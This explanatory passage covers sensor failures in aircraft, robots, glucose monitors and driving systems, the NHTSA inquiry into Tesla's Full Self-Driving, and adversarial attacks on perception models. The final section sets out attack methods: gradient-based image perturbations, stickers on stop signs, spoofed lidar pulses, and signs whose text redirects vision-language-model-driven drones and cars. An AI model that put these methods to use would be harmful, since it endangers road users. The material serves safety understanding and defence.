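With β at 5%, the first term is 5 × 10⁻⁶ and the second is 2.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the vote fails about 5 times in a million flights, nearly 170 times as often as with independent faults. In the table, which compares different arrangements, any failure of two or more redundant sensors counts as dangerous.

| Arrangement | Effect of one faulty sensor | Dangerous failures per million flights, independent faults | With 5% common-cause faults |
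| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor | The system acts on a false value | 100 | 100 |
| Two sensors, compared | The function switches off | 0.01 | About 5 |
| Three sensors, majority vote | The other two outvote it | 0.03 | About 5 |

Adding a fourth or fifth sensor of the same kind would barely reduce the last figure, because a common cause disables them all. Common-cause faults would have to fall to about 3 in 10,000 of all faults to matter as little as independent ones. Designers can reduce them by using sensors that work on different principles, or by calculating the quantity from other measurements.

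MCAS originally relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft carried two. Boeing has since changed the software so that MCAS turns on only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading and never moves the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter with the control column. MCAS can be switched off when the sensors disagree because the aircraft can fly safely without it, but a function that must keep working needs a third source of data. A US law of December 2022 requires 737 MAX aircraft to receive a system that estimates the angle of attack from other data, though the deadline depends on when the largest version is certified.

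### XL Airways 888T: two sensors that agreed

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. XL Airways Germany was about to return the leased aircraft to Air New Zealand, and the crew was carrying out checks. According to the BEA's 2010 report, workers had rinsed the aircraft with water three days earlier without covering its angle-of-attack sensors. Water entered two of the three sensors and froze during the flight, locking both vanes at almost the same angle.

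The A320's software normally stops a pilot from raising the nose far enough to stall. In this case, the software relied on the two frozen sensors, which agreed with each other, and disregarded the working third sensor. To check the stall protection, the crew deliberately let the aircraft slow down at about 3,000 feet, although the test programme called for 14,000. The protection never engaged because the frozen readings stayed normal as the real angle of attack increased.

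The stall warning did sound, probably triggered by the third sensor. By then, the automatic trim had moved the stabiliser fully nose-up. When the pilots applied full thrust, the nose rose sharply, and they lost control with too little height to recover.

A false high reading made MCAS push the nose down unnecessarily. On the A320, false normal readings kept the protection from acting when it was needed. The BEA criticised the crew's decision to test at low altitude, which contributed to the crash. But a majority vote among the sensors could not have protected them, since one mistake on the ground had disabled two of the three.

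### Qantas 72: a spike that passed the filter

A voting system can also fail with only one faulty unit. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its flight control computers twice pushed the nose down. The first and more violent manoeuvre threw passengers and crew against the ceiling. Nobody died, but at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2011).

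The A330 has three air data units, each with its own angle-of-attack sensor. One unit began to send brief spikes, some showing an angle of 50.6° when the true angle was about 2°. Investigators found that the unit sometimes attached the wrong label to its data, so an altitude could reach the flight control computers as an angle of attack. They did not find what triggered the mislabelling.

The flight control computers compared each reading with the median of all three, but steered by the average of units 1 and 2. Averaging a sensor on the left with one on the right cancels errors that arise when the aircraft flies slightly sideways. With readings of 50.6°, 2° and 2°, however, the median is still 2°, while the average of the first two is 26.3°.

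A filter was supposed to remove such spikes. When unit 1 or 2 differed too much from the median, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds and then accepted new readings. This worked for a single short spike, but if a second spike came 1.2 seconds after the first, the computers accepted it. They responded to what appeared to be an imminent stall by lowering the nose.

Airbus had not foreseen this timing, and the bureau knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. The injuries resulted from both a sensor-system malfunction, which produced a faulty reading, and a functional insufficiency, the computers' flawed rule for rejecting it.

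### The robot death in South Korea

On the evening of 7 November 2023, an industrial robot crushed a worker in his 40s at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. News outlets around the world reported that the robot had mistaken him for a box. The claim appeared in early reports from the Yonhap news agency, and The Korea Times repeated those reports the next day in *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023).

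Some of the facts are well supported. The man worked for a robot company and was checking the robot's sensor at about 7:45 p.m. when the gripper crushed his face and chest, according to the local police account in The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*. The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death after confusing him with box* adds that the company had postponed a test run by two days because of reported problems with that sensor.

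The police later cast doubt on the idea that the robot had confused a person with a box. An investigator told CBS News that the machine simply moved boxes onto pallets and was not an advanced robot with artificial intelligence. If it had no way to distinguish people from boxes, it could not confuse them. Another police official told the Associated Press that security footage showed the man near the robot with a box in his hands, which may have triggered its movement. In that case the sensor might have worked correctly.

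SunStar's *Robot crushes worker to death* reports that early evidence pointed to human error rather than a fault in the machine, though police were still investigating the robot's design. A sensor malfunction is therefore possible but unproven. The more important safety question may be why the robot could move while someone was within its reach.

In June 2016, a 20-year-old machine operator and three co-workers at an Alabama car-parts factory entered a robot's enclosed work area to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted and fatally crushed the operator. The US Department of Labor (2023) reports that inspectors cited the company for 51 safety violations, that a judge upheld most of them, and that the company will pay more than $1.3 million in penalties.

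The sensor fault in Alabama brought people into the robot's work area to fix the problem, and nothing prevented the robot from restarting. The fault did not cause the robot to misidentify the victim. Stopping when a sensor fails is usually safer than acting on a false value, but only if the machine stays stopped while people repair it.

### Glucose sensors and automated insulin

Continuous glucose monitors measure sugar in the fluid under the skin and send the reading to a phone, a reader or an insulin pump. In November 2025, the US company Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low readings. *FDA flags Abbott glucose sensors after deaths, injuries* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the warning covered about 3 million sensors distributed in the United States and that Abbott blamed a manufacturing problem.

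By 14 November 2025, Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault. FOX 13's *FDA* (2026) reports 860 serious injuries and seven deaths as of 7 January 2026. The FDA put the recall in its most serious category, according to its *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. These counts don't establish that the fault caused each death. They also can't be used to calculate a death rate, because the 3 million sensors were in the United States and all seven deaths were elsewhere.

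The FDA's warning, reproduced in the Alabama Board of Medical Examiners' *FDA ALERT*, describes harm through people's own decisions. Someone who sees a falsely low blood sugar reading for a long time may eat too many carbohydrates, or skip or delay insulin. Both raise blood sugar that may already be too high.

An automated pump could make the same error without any human decision. Some pumps adjust insulin every few minutes based on a glucose sensor's readings, and several, including the iLet in the United States, can use the Libre 3 Plus. If a pump is set to maintain 6 mmol/L and its sensor reads 4 mmol/L too low, it will tend to keep the true level at about 10 mmol/L. A larger error could make the pump stop delivering insulin. Pump users usually have no long-acting insulin in their bodies, so within hours they can develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood.

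No published account links any of the seven deaths to automated insulin dosing. The public figures don't rule it out, because they don't separate people whose pumps set doses automatically from people who chose their own doses. Pump records could show whether automated dosing was involved, because they contain both the glucose readings and the insulin the pump delivered in response.

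## What happens when sensors work but conditions blind them?

A camera facing a low sun may lose most of the contrast that a detector needs to separate a car from the road behind it. The camera has no fault, unlike the miscalibrated vane on Lion Air 610, so testing its electronics would not reveal the problem. Software can respond safely to this sensor degradation only if it detects the loss in time.

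### How sun, fog and dirt weaken the signal

Low sun impairs a camera mostly through stray light, which scatters in the lens and on the windscreen and spreads across the image. In an invented example, a pixel imaging a distant car collects 400 photons and a pixel imaging the road behind it collects 600. The contrast, defined as the difference divided by the sum, is 20%. If stray light adds 9,000 photons to both pixels, the difference is still 200, but the contrast falls to about 1%.

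Subtracting the stray light afterwards doesn't fully repair the image. Photon counts vary at random by about the square root of their size, so the variation in each pixel grows from about 22 photons to about 97. The difference between car and road falls from nine times this variation to only twice. Software can average over many pixels to find a large, close object, but a distant car covers few pixels. If the light pushes the car and road pixels to their maximum value, the difference disappears.

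Fog removes contrast with distance. If V is the visibility, defined as the distance at which 5% of the original contrast remains, the share left at distance z is approximately:

e^(−3z/V)

In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, a dark car 50 metres away keeps 22% of its contrast. Lidar light is cut to 22% on the way out and again on the way back, so only 5% of the usual echo returns from that distance. Droplets close to the sensor also send back echoes, which can look like objects.

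Radar passes through fog almost unaffected because its waves are about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet. Raindrops are closer in size to that wavelength, so heavy rain weakens radar more than fog does.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low sun | Washed-out or saturated image | Some added noise | Practically no effect |
| Fog, dust or smoke | Contrast falls with distance | Weaker echoes, false points | Little effect |
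| Heavy rain and spray | Blurred or hidden view | Weaker echoes, false points | Some loss of range |
| Darkness | Noisy image, range limited by headlights | Almost no effect | No effect |
| Dirt, snow or ice on the sensor | Blurred or blocked view | Blocked view | Little effect from thin dirt, but wet snow can block it |

A car can counter some of these conditions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, notes that wipers can clear rain, headlights can deal with darkness, and a change of exposure may deal with light shining into a camera. NHTSA uses the term "reduced visibility conditions" only for those the vehicle cannot counter. Condensation inside a camera's housing may be one of them. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* claims that condensation forms in Tesla's cameras in cold or humid weather and that the software sometimes fails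 to detect it.

### Why a blinded detector can report an empty road

A detector's object list normally doesn't record which parts of the road the detector couldn't examine, so a washed-out image and a clear image of an empty lane can both produce an empty list.

The two lists don't carry the same risk. Let p be the probability that a vehicle is in the lane ahead before the software checks the image, and m the detector's miss rate in the current conditions. Ignoring false alarms, the probability that a vehicle is there although the detector found none is:

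p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

With p at 1% and a miss rate of 2% in clear weather, the remaining probability is 0.02%. If glare raises the miss rate to 95%, the remaining probability is 0.95%, about 47 times as high. That is well above the 0.1% braking threshold from the earlier example, but software that uses the clear-weather miss rate will hold the car's speed.

The detector's confidence score may not reveal that conditions have blinded the sensor. A model that has to class each patch of an image as either vehicle or background splits 100% probability between the two, with no option for "cannot tell". A patch whitened by glare resembles the pale sky and bare road that made up much of the background in the model's training images, so the model can class it as background with high confidence.

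Earlier detections help only briefly. If a car ahead disappears into glare, the tracker can keep predicting its position from its last known speed, but it must eventually drop the track, or it would keep reporting vehicles that have since turned off. The prediction also fails if the car brakes after the camera loses it.

### Williston, May 2016

In its first public explanation of a fatal crash, Tesla blamed this kind of poor contrast. On 7 May 2016, a Model S running Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a trailer crossing the road near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver, Joshua Brown. In a blog post that June, Tesla wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against a brightly lit sky.

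Cullen (2017), in *NTSB Faults Trucker and Motorist in Fatal Tesla Crash*, reports the NTSB's conclusion that the car's automation was not designed to identify a truck crossing its path and could not do so. The system therefore neither warned the driver nor braked. The NTSB's findings do not depend on sky conditions, so a dark trailer under a grey sky could have gone undetected as well.

The car also had a forward radar, which a trailer's colour doesn't affect. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote at the time that the radar filtered out anything resembling an overhead road sign, to avoid false braking. The bright sky may have made the trailer harder to detect by camera, but the evidence better supports a functional insufficiency in a system built mainly for traffic travelling in the same direction.

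The NTSB identified the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield and Brown's inattention, which it attributed to over-reliance on the automation. It said Tesla's design had permitted this over-reliance, and recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. To apply that restriction to light and weather, the software must be able to detect when conditions have become unsuitable.

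### Degradation detection

The system has to detect when its sensors no longer provide enough information, which engineers call degradation detection, and then warn the driver, slow down or stop.

Software can detect degradation by measuring image properties, for example contrast or the number of saturated pixels, or by using a second model trained on labelled images of fog, glare and dust. It can also compare sensors. If a lorry 40 metres ahead disappears from the camera image but not from the radar data, it is probably still there, which suggests that the camera's view is degraded.

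Each method needs a threshold, with the same trade-off as in braking. A sensitive detector would warn drivers whenever the sun was low, and they would learn to ignore the warnings. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its thresholds, the numbers of correct and false detections, and data on any rise in missed detections after changes meant to reduce false braking.

A warning works only if it gives the driver enough time to stop. Suppose a car is travelling at 70 mph (113 km/h) towards a stopped vehicle. If the driver needs 2 seconds to look up and react, then brakes at 0.7 g, the car covers 63 metres before the brakes take effect and another 71 while stopping. The warning therefore has to come at least 4.3 seconds before the car would reach the vehicle. The driver must also be able to see the vehicle. They may be able to see it in glare that stops a camera from detecting it, but dense fog hides it from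 both.

Slowing down doesn't depend on the driver. If the detector can find a vehicle only within a distance d, the car has to be able to stop within d:

v × t + v² / (2a) ≤ d

Here v is the car's speed, t the delay before it brakes and a its deceleration. In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, a detector that needs 10% of the original contrast will detect another car at about 38 metres. With a delay of half a second and braking at 0.5 g on a wet road, the highest safe speed is about 38 mph (61 km/h). The calculation depends on d, which the car can estimate only if it has detected the fog. Slowing also risks a rear-end collision if the driver behind can't see the car in time.

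### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The largest public inquiry into whether a driving system detects when conditions degrade its sensing concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that relies on cameras alone. NHTSA opened the inquiry on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). In one crash, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* identifies the car as a 2021 Model Y.

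NHTSA closed this first stage on 18 March 2026 and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. Its closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports nine crashes, one death and one injury. The agency wrote that in the crashes it had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

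Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, though the summary doesn't give their number. In these crashes, the system detected no degradation or warned too late for the driver to react. In every one, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or never detected it. One would expect this pattern from a detector that treats a washed-out image as an empty road, but NHTSA has not published the camera data that could confirm that explanation.

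Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 and one day after it submitted its report to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. An earlier warning doesn't necessarily prevent a crash, however, and Tesla doesn't claim that the update might have affected the other six.

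In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. In the document opening its engineering analysis, NHTSA extended its concern to the updated system as well as the original. It estimated that the inquiry covers 3,203,754 vehicles and listed six more recent incidents for analysis.

Nine is probably an undercount. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying all crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Senator Markey's office adds that Tesla may receive no data from a crash severe enough to destroy the car's data link.

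Even a complete count wouldn't show whether FSD is worse than a human driver in these conditions, because people also crash in fog and glare. A comparison would need the distance FSD has driven in reduced visibility, but NHTSA has requested mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, not by weather. The agency can still find a defect without that comparison, because it is investigating whether the system detects its own degradation and warns the driver appropriately.

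### Tesla's answers

Tesla has kept most of its answers confidential. Its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) argues that publication would give competitors detailed knowledge of how FSD works in reduced visibility, and that "nefarious actors" could use the material to smear the brand. After a further exchange in July 2025, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) recorded that no public version of Tesla's response was available. In December 2025, Tesla requested the same protection for data on 22 incidents.

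On an earnings call in April 2025, the company described a "direct photon-counting" capability that, according to NHTSA's summary, eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its cameras. Working from raw sensor counts could plausibly help, because ordinary image processing can round away small differences in brightness. But it cannot remove the random variation that stray light adds or recover detail from saturated pixels. NHTSA has asked for a technical description, test results and a list of the cars that have the feature.

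In the same letter, dated 2 July 2026, the agency asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and requests any safety tests of the change. It also asks Tesla whether 15 public statements imply more capability than the system has. One is Tesla's claim that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". Another is Musk's statement that FSD "can operate in all conditions", which he wrote in reply to a post with a video that reported trouble in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

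Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those on photon counting and the individual crashes.

Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı*, a Turkish newspaper report on version 15 of FSD, relays Tesla's claims that a new image-processing model has cut the rate of safety-critical driver interventions by a factor of 25 and that the software adapts better to bad weather. Tesla hasn't explained how it calculated the figure, which isn't specific to fog or glare.

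Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) listed no recall or finding from the investigation in October 2026, and none appears to have followed by early December. Electrek writes that NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, so this one would be due by September 2027. The evidence so far shows that people crashed in reduced visibility with FSD engaged and that one pedestrian died. NHTSA has raised a concern about the cause but has not determined that a defect exists.

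### The case for cameras alone

Tesla dropped forward radar from its cars in 2021. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which Musk defended the decision. He argued that cameras had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio, and that a car would be safer without it.

This can be true of a real car. Suppose the camera's estimate of a vehicle's sideways position is typically off by 1 metre and the radar's by 3 metres, with independent errors. A plain average of the two is off by about 1.6 metres, which is worse than the camera alone and enough to put a parked car in the wrong lane. Software that weights each sensor by the inverse of its squared error does better, with a combined error of:

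1 / √(1/1² + 1/3²) ≈ 0.95 metres

That is a gain of only 5 centimetres in return for another part that can fail and another source of false braking.

Musk has also argued that people drive with their eyes. Road signs, traffic lights and lane markings are designed to be seen, and only a camera can read most of them, so a car with blinded cameras has to slow or stop even if it has other sensors. Cameras are also cheap enough to fit to every car, and a safety system prevents more crashes if more people can afford it.

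Some recent tests support the view that good cameras alone can outperform a poor combination of camera and radar. In Kidd and Spivey's tests with pedestrian dummies, the Subaru, which uses two forward cameras and no radar, did far better than the Honda and Mazda, which use a camera and radar. In the AAA's night tests, the Tesla Model 3 clearly beat the Honda Accord, which also uses a camera and radar, but did slightly worse than the Toyota Camry, which has the same combination. However, the cars' software also differed, and both sets of tests took place at night without fog or glare.

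### The case for a second kind of sensor

The argument for adding radar or lidar is strongest in the conditions that those tests left out. If glare raises the camera's typical error from 1 metre to 10, the same radar becomes far more valuable:

| Method | Error in clear weather | Error in glare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera alone | 1.0 m | 10.0 m |
| Both, with clear-weather weights | 0.95 m | 9.0 m |
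| Both, with weights adjusted to conditions | 0.95 m | 2.9 m |

Average performance hides this benefit because most driving is in clear conditions. Musk conceded part of the point in the same messages, writing that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but he objected that no such radar existed. Fred Lambert, the Electrek editor who received the messages, replied that it did, and writes that such radars are now common.

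Tesla's engineers reportedly warned Musk that cameras blinded by rain or sun could cause crashes. NHTSA holds an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. Its contents are not public. Electrek expects it to show that radar detects what cameras miss, but Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* notes that the title could be ironic or refer to one narrow scenario.

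Most direct evidence on how sensors perform in bad weather comes from research data. Paek, Kong and Wijaya recorded roads in fog, rain and snow for their K-Radar dataset (2022) and found radar more robust than lidar in these conditions. This is consistent with the physics, since fog weakens lidar light on its way out and again on its way back. It suggests that radar is the more useful addition to a camera in fog, while lidar is more useful in the dark.

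Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, and have a much lower rate of pedestrian-injury crashes than human drivers. But Waymo also chooses where its cars operate and uses different software, so we can't tell from its record how much of the difference is due to lidar or radar. No public study has compared otherwise identical cars with and without radar in the kinds of glare, fog and dust present in the Tesla crashes.

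A second sensor helps only if the software acts on what it detects. Suppose glare makes the camera miss 90% of vehicles while the radar misses 20%, independently. A car that brakes when either sensor detects a vehicle misses 18%, but one that requires both to agree misses 92%, slightly more than the camera alone would. The Ford in Philadelphia had radar but did not brake, because its software needed high confidence in the combined data.

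The table also shows that adding radar reduces the error in glare only from 10 metres to 9 if the software keeps weighting the camera as it does in clear weather. The software therefore still needs to detect when a sensor is degraded, although adding radar makes this easier by providing readings to check the camera against. Radar doesn't help when wet snow covers both sensors or when a parked van hides a child from both.

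## How does an adversarial input fool a perception system?

An attacker can alter an image in the way that most disrupts the detector, and the change can be too small for a person to notice. Fog and glare also degrade images, but how they do so doesn't depend on which features the detector uses.

### The largest error within a small change

Let x be an image, y its correct label and J the model's error, with θ again standing for the model's parameters. To create an adversarial example, an attacker looks for the change δ that solves this problem:

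maximise over δ: J(θ, x + δ, y), where no element of δ is larger than ε

The limit ε keeps the altered image close to the original. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 4, no pixel may change by more than 4 steps. Researchers also use other limits, such as one on the total change across the image.

Some driving models output a number, such as a steering angle, instead of a label. For these models, *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) looks for the change to the image that moves the output furthest. In one example, an imperceptible change moved the predicted steering angle from 0.1° to 21°. Zhang and colleagues also computed patterns that each worked on most images in a driving recording. The average steering error was 29.2° for one model and 25.6° for another, but only 3.5° for a third. They had full access to the models and tested them on edited recordings, not in a car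 on the road, where each steering error would also change the next image.

An attacker can't try every possible δ, so they use the gradient to guide the search. The gradient is a list with one number per pixel, the rate at which the error would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Training uses a similar list for the parameters to adjust them and reduce the error, whereas an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels to increase it.

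Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step formula:

δ = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓ J is the gradient, and "sign" keeps only its plus or minus for each pixel. Every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the error. On handwritten digits, with ε at a quarter of the range from black to white, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can still read digits altered this much. In a photograph, changing each pixel by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store was enough to change another network's answer.

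Later methods take many smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. They find more damaging changes but need more computation.

### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. With n inputs and weights that average m in size, the worst shift of ε per input moves the output by:

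ε × m × n

Shifting each of 10,000 inputs by 0.01 can change a model's output by 10 if the weights average 0.1 in magnitude. If the outputs normally lie within a few units of the boundary between two classes, a change that large reverses almost any decision.

Random shifts of the same size largely cancel, because about half push the output up and half push it down. If every weight is 0.1 in size, what remains is typically:

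ε × m × √n = 0.01 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.1

Random noise has a hundredth of the effect of a deliberate change of the same size. With a million inputs it would have a thousandth, so a model can tolerate ordinary camera noise and still fail when an attacker changes each pixel by the same amount as the noise. Adding random noise during training barely helps for the same reason. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried it, the network still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial digits.

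The linear account explains why even very simple models are vulnerable. A basic classifier that confused 3s and 7s only 1.6% of the time got 99% of them wrong after the one-step attack. The linear account fits deep networks less well. Deep networks are often made up of many linear pieces, and the account assumes the original and altered images lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie on different pieces, and that the network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. Many small shifts may still add up in such a network, but the simple formula no longer predicts the result.

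### Fragile patterns and overlapping features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial attacks exploit real patterns in the data. A network trained only for accuracy uses any pattern that predicts the label, including ones people don't notice. For example, a faint texture common on stop signs could help a detector in every test, but an attacker could overwrite it with a tiny change.

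"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Each image was altered slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled with that wrong class. To a person, the whole collection looked mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it classified 63.3% of unaltered images correctly when the wrong classes were chosen at random, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% after normal training.

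In a second version, every image of one class received the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still classified 43.7% of images correctly, so the tiny changes must have carried useful information about the classes.

This account also explains why an attack computed for one model often works on another. Models trained on similar data learn similar fragile patterns, so an attacker may not need a copy of the car's software.

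Fragile patterns may not be the only cause of adversarial examples, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many fragile patterns are small parts of things people see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

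Gorton and Lewis (2025) offer a third explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. This rarely matters on ordinary images, but an attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features so that their effects add up on one target. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear example, applied inside the network.

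In toy models that represented 100 features with only 20 units, Gorton and Lewis found that more overlap between features generally made a model more vulnerable to attack, and that training against attacks reduced the overlap. In a real image network, they could test only whether this training reduced overlap, which they measured indirectly. They write that researchers still don't agree on the mechanism behind adversarial inputs.

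The dispute affects whether a defence is likely to make a model less accurate. Engineers might repair a blind spot without reducing accuracy. If they stop the model from using a fragile but informative pattern, they should expect it to make more mistakes on ordinary images.

### From image files to road signs

All these experiments changed the pixels of a stored image. Someone who alters a real road sign can't control the pixels the camera records. A stop sign 76 centimetres wide spans 76 pixels at 10 metres in a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, but only 15 at 50 metres, where fine details blur together. The viewing angle distorts the pattern, sunlight and shade change its brightness, a printer can't reproduce every colour, and the attacker can't control the background.

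A change that depends on exact pixel values rarely survives all this. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, therefore included the viewing conditions in the optimisation. Let t stand for one combination of distance, angle, light and camera noise, and t(x′) for the altered object as the camera would record it under those conditions. They looked for the x′ that solves:

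maximise over x′: average over t of log P(target class | t(x′))

They also penalised visible differences from the original. With this method they 3D-printed a turtle that an image classifier labelled as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from many viewpoints, as another wrong object in 16, and correctly in 2. The classifier labelled a baseball made the same way as an espresso in 59 photographs and as a baseball in 10. It recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time.

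Athalye and colleagues found that an attack generally has to change the input more to work across a wider range of conditions. An attack that works from every distance and angle is therefore easier for people to notice.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, used a visible change designed to look like graffiti. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60°. Their classifier labelled it as a 45 mph speed limit sign from all 15. They then drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph while filming it with a smartphone. The classifier made the same error in 84.8% of the frames they sampled, so a system that took a majority vote over those frames would have reported a speed limit sign.

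Some of the wrong answers had low confidence scores. At 4 of the 15 positions, "speed limit 45" scored below 0.5, and at one of them it beat "stop" by only 0.39 to 0.30. A system that required a score of at least 0.5 would have rejected those four readings, but it still wouldn't have recognised the stop sign.

### Classifiers and detectors

Eykholt and colleagues tested classifiers they had built themselves on images they had cropped to the sign by hand, whereas a car's detector has to find the sign first. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same photographs and videos. Both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

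Lu and colleagues suggested several reasons why physical patterns that fool classifiers may not fool detectors. Cropping each image closely and resizing it for a classifier removes much of the effect of distance and angle. A detector places its own boxes, somewhat inaccurately, so the pattern's position within the box shifts. The classifiers also used images of only 32 by 32 pixels, which give an attacker fewer pixels to change. They concluded that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fools a detector, but did not rule one out.

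The objection was fair but did not hold for long. With rougher cropping, Eykholt and colleagues still got the intended wrong label in an average of 70% of cases for one classifier and 60% for the other. They also report that an improved version of their method succeeded against YOLO. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker placed on the camera instead of the object, which changes how the system classifies objects in view without anyone altering them.

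Fooling a detector may not cause a crash. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues showing that attacks that cause more than 70% missed detections can fail to affect a complete driving system with tracking, planning and control.

### Patterns, false signals and text

An attacker can aim at the model, at the sensor, or at a language model that reads text in the scene.

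| Attack | What the attacker changes | Sensor data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pattern on an object | The appearance of a sign, road surface or garment | Accurate |
| False signal | The light, sound or radio waves that reach a sensor | False |
| Projected object or lane line | The scene, in a way people can see too | Accurate |
| Text in the scene | The words on a sign or other surface | Accurate |

False signals often exploit the way a sensor measures. A lidar calculates distance from the time a light pulse takes to return, so a false pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds after the sensor fires appears as a point 15 metres away. A satellite-navigation receiver also uses arrival times, so an error of 100 nanoseconds changes the calculated distance to a satellite by about 30 metres. Sound can blur a camera's images by disturbing the motion sensors that stabilise it, and electromagnetic interference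 can add coloured strips to the images.

In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) simulated both of these camera attacks and a digital one that fills the image with false objects. They ran two research driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1,130-metre route through a virtual town. They scored each run by multiplying the share of the route completed by a penalty for every offence, with hitting a pedestrian halving the score.

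In the worst case, the score fell by 99%, even though the attacks left lidar and all other sensors untouched. Attacking only some of the images still caused severe failures. The result comes from a single simulated route, but it suggests that an intact second sensor doesn't protect a car whose software relies heavily on the camera.

A projected lane line, unlike an adversarial example, contains no fragile pattern. The camera records it correctly, and the model recognises it as a lane line. When Nguyen and colleagues projected false lane lines in front of small robot cars, the cars' steering deviated strongly. The cars travelled at only 1 to 2 metres per second and had a single camera, with no other sensor to check it against.

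Text in a scene affects systems built on vision-language models, which process images and words together. In 2021, OpenAI researchers stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and the company's CLIP model classified the apple as an iPod. Newer models can also treat words in a scene as instructions. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues used misleading signs to redirect drones and driving software controlled by such models, mostly in simulation but also on a real robotic vehicle. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites work that found systematic weaknesses in how such agents link language to image content.

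An attacker can fool a perception system with plain, legible words instead of a hidden pattern. The software can't ignore text, because a car has to obey a temporary sign that a road worker holds up. It has to judge who put the words there and whether that person has authority, which may not be clear from the image.

### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data and updates them as the model changes. In its standard form, it replaces the ordinary average error with:

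minimise over θ: average over images of max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y)

Adversarial training resembles the minimax rule for the worst-off group, but the worst case is the most damaging change to each image. In early experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, it cut the error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9% and slightly reduced errors on ordinary digits.

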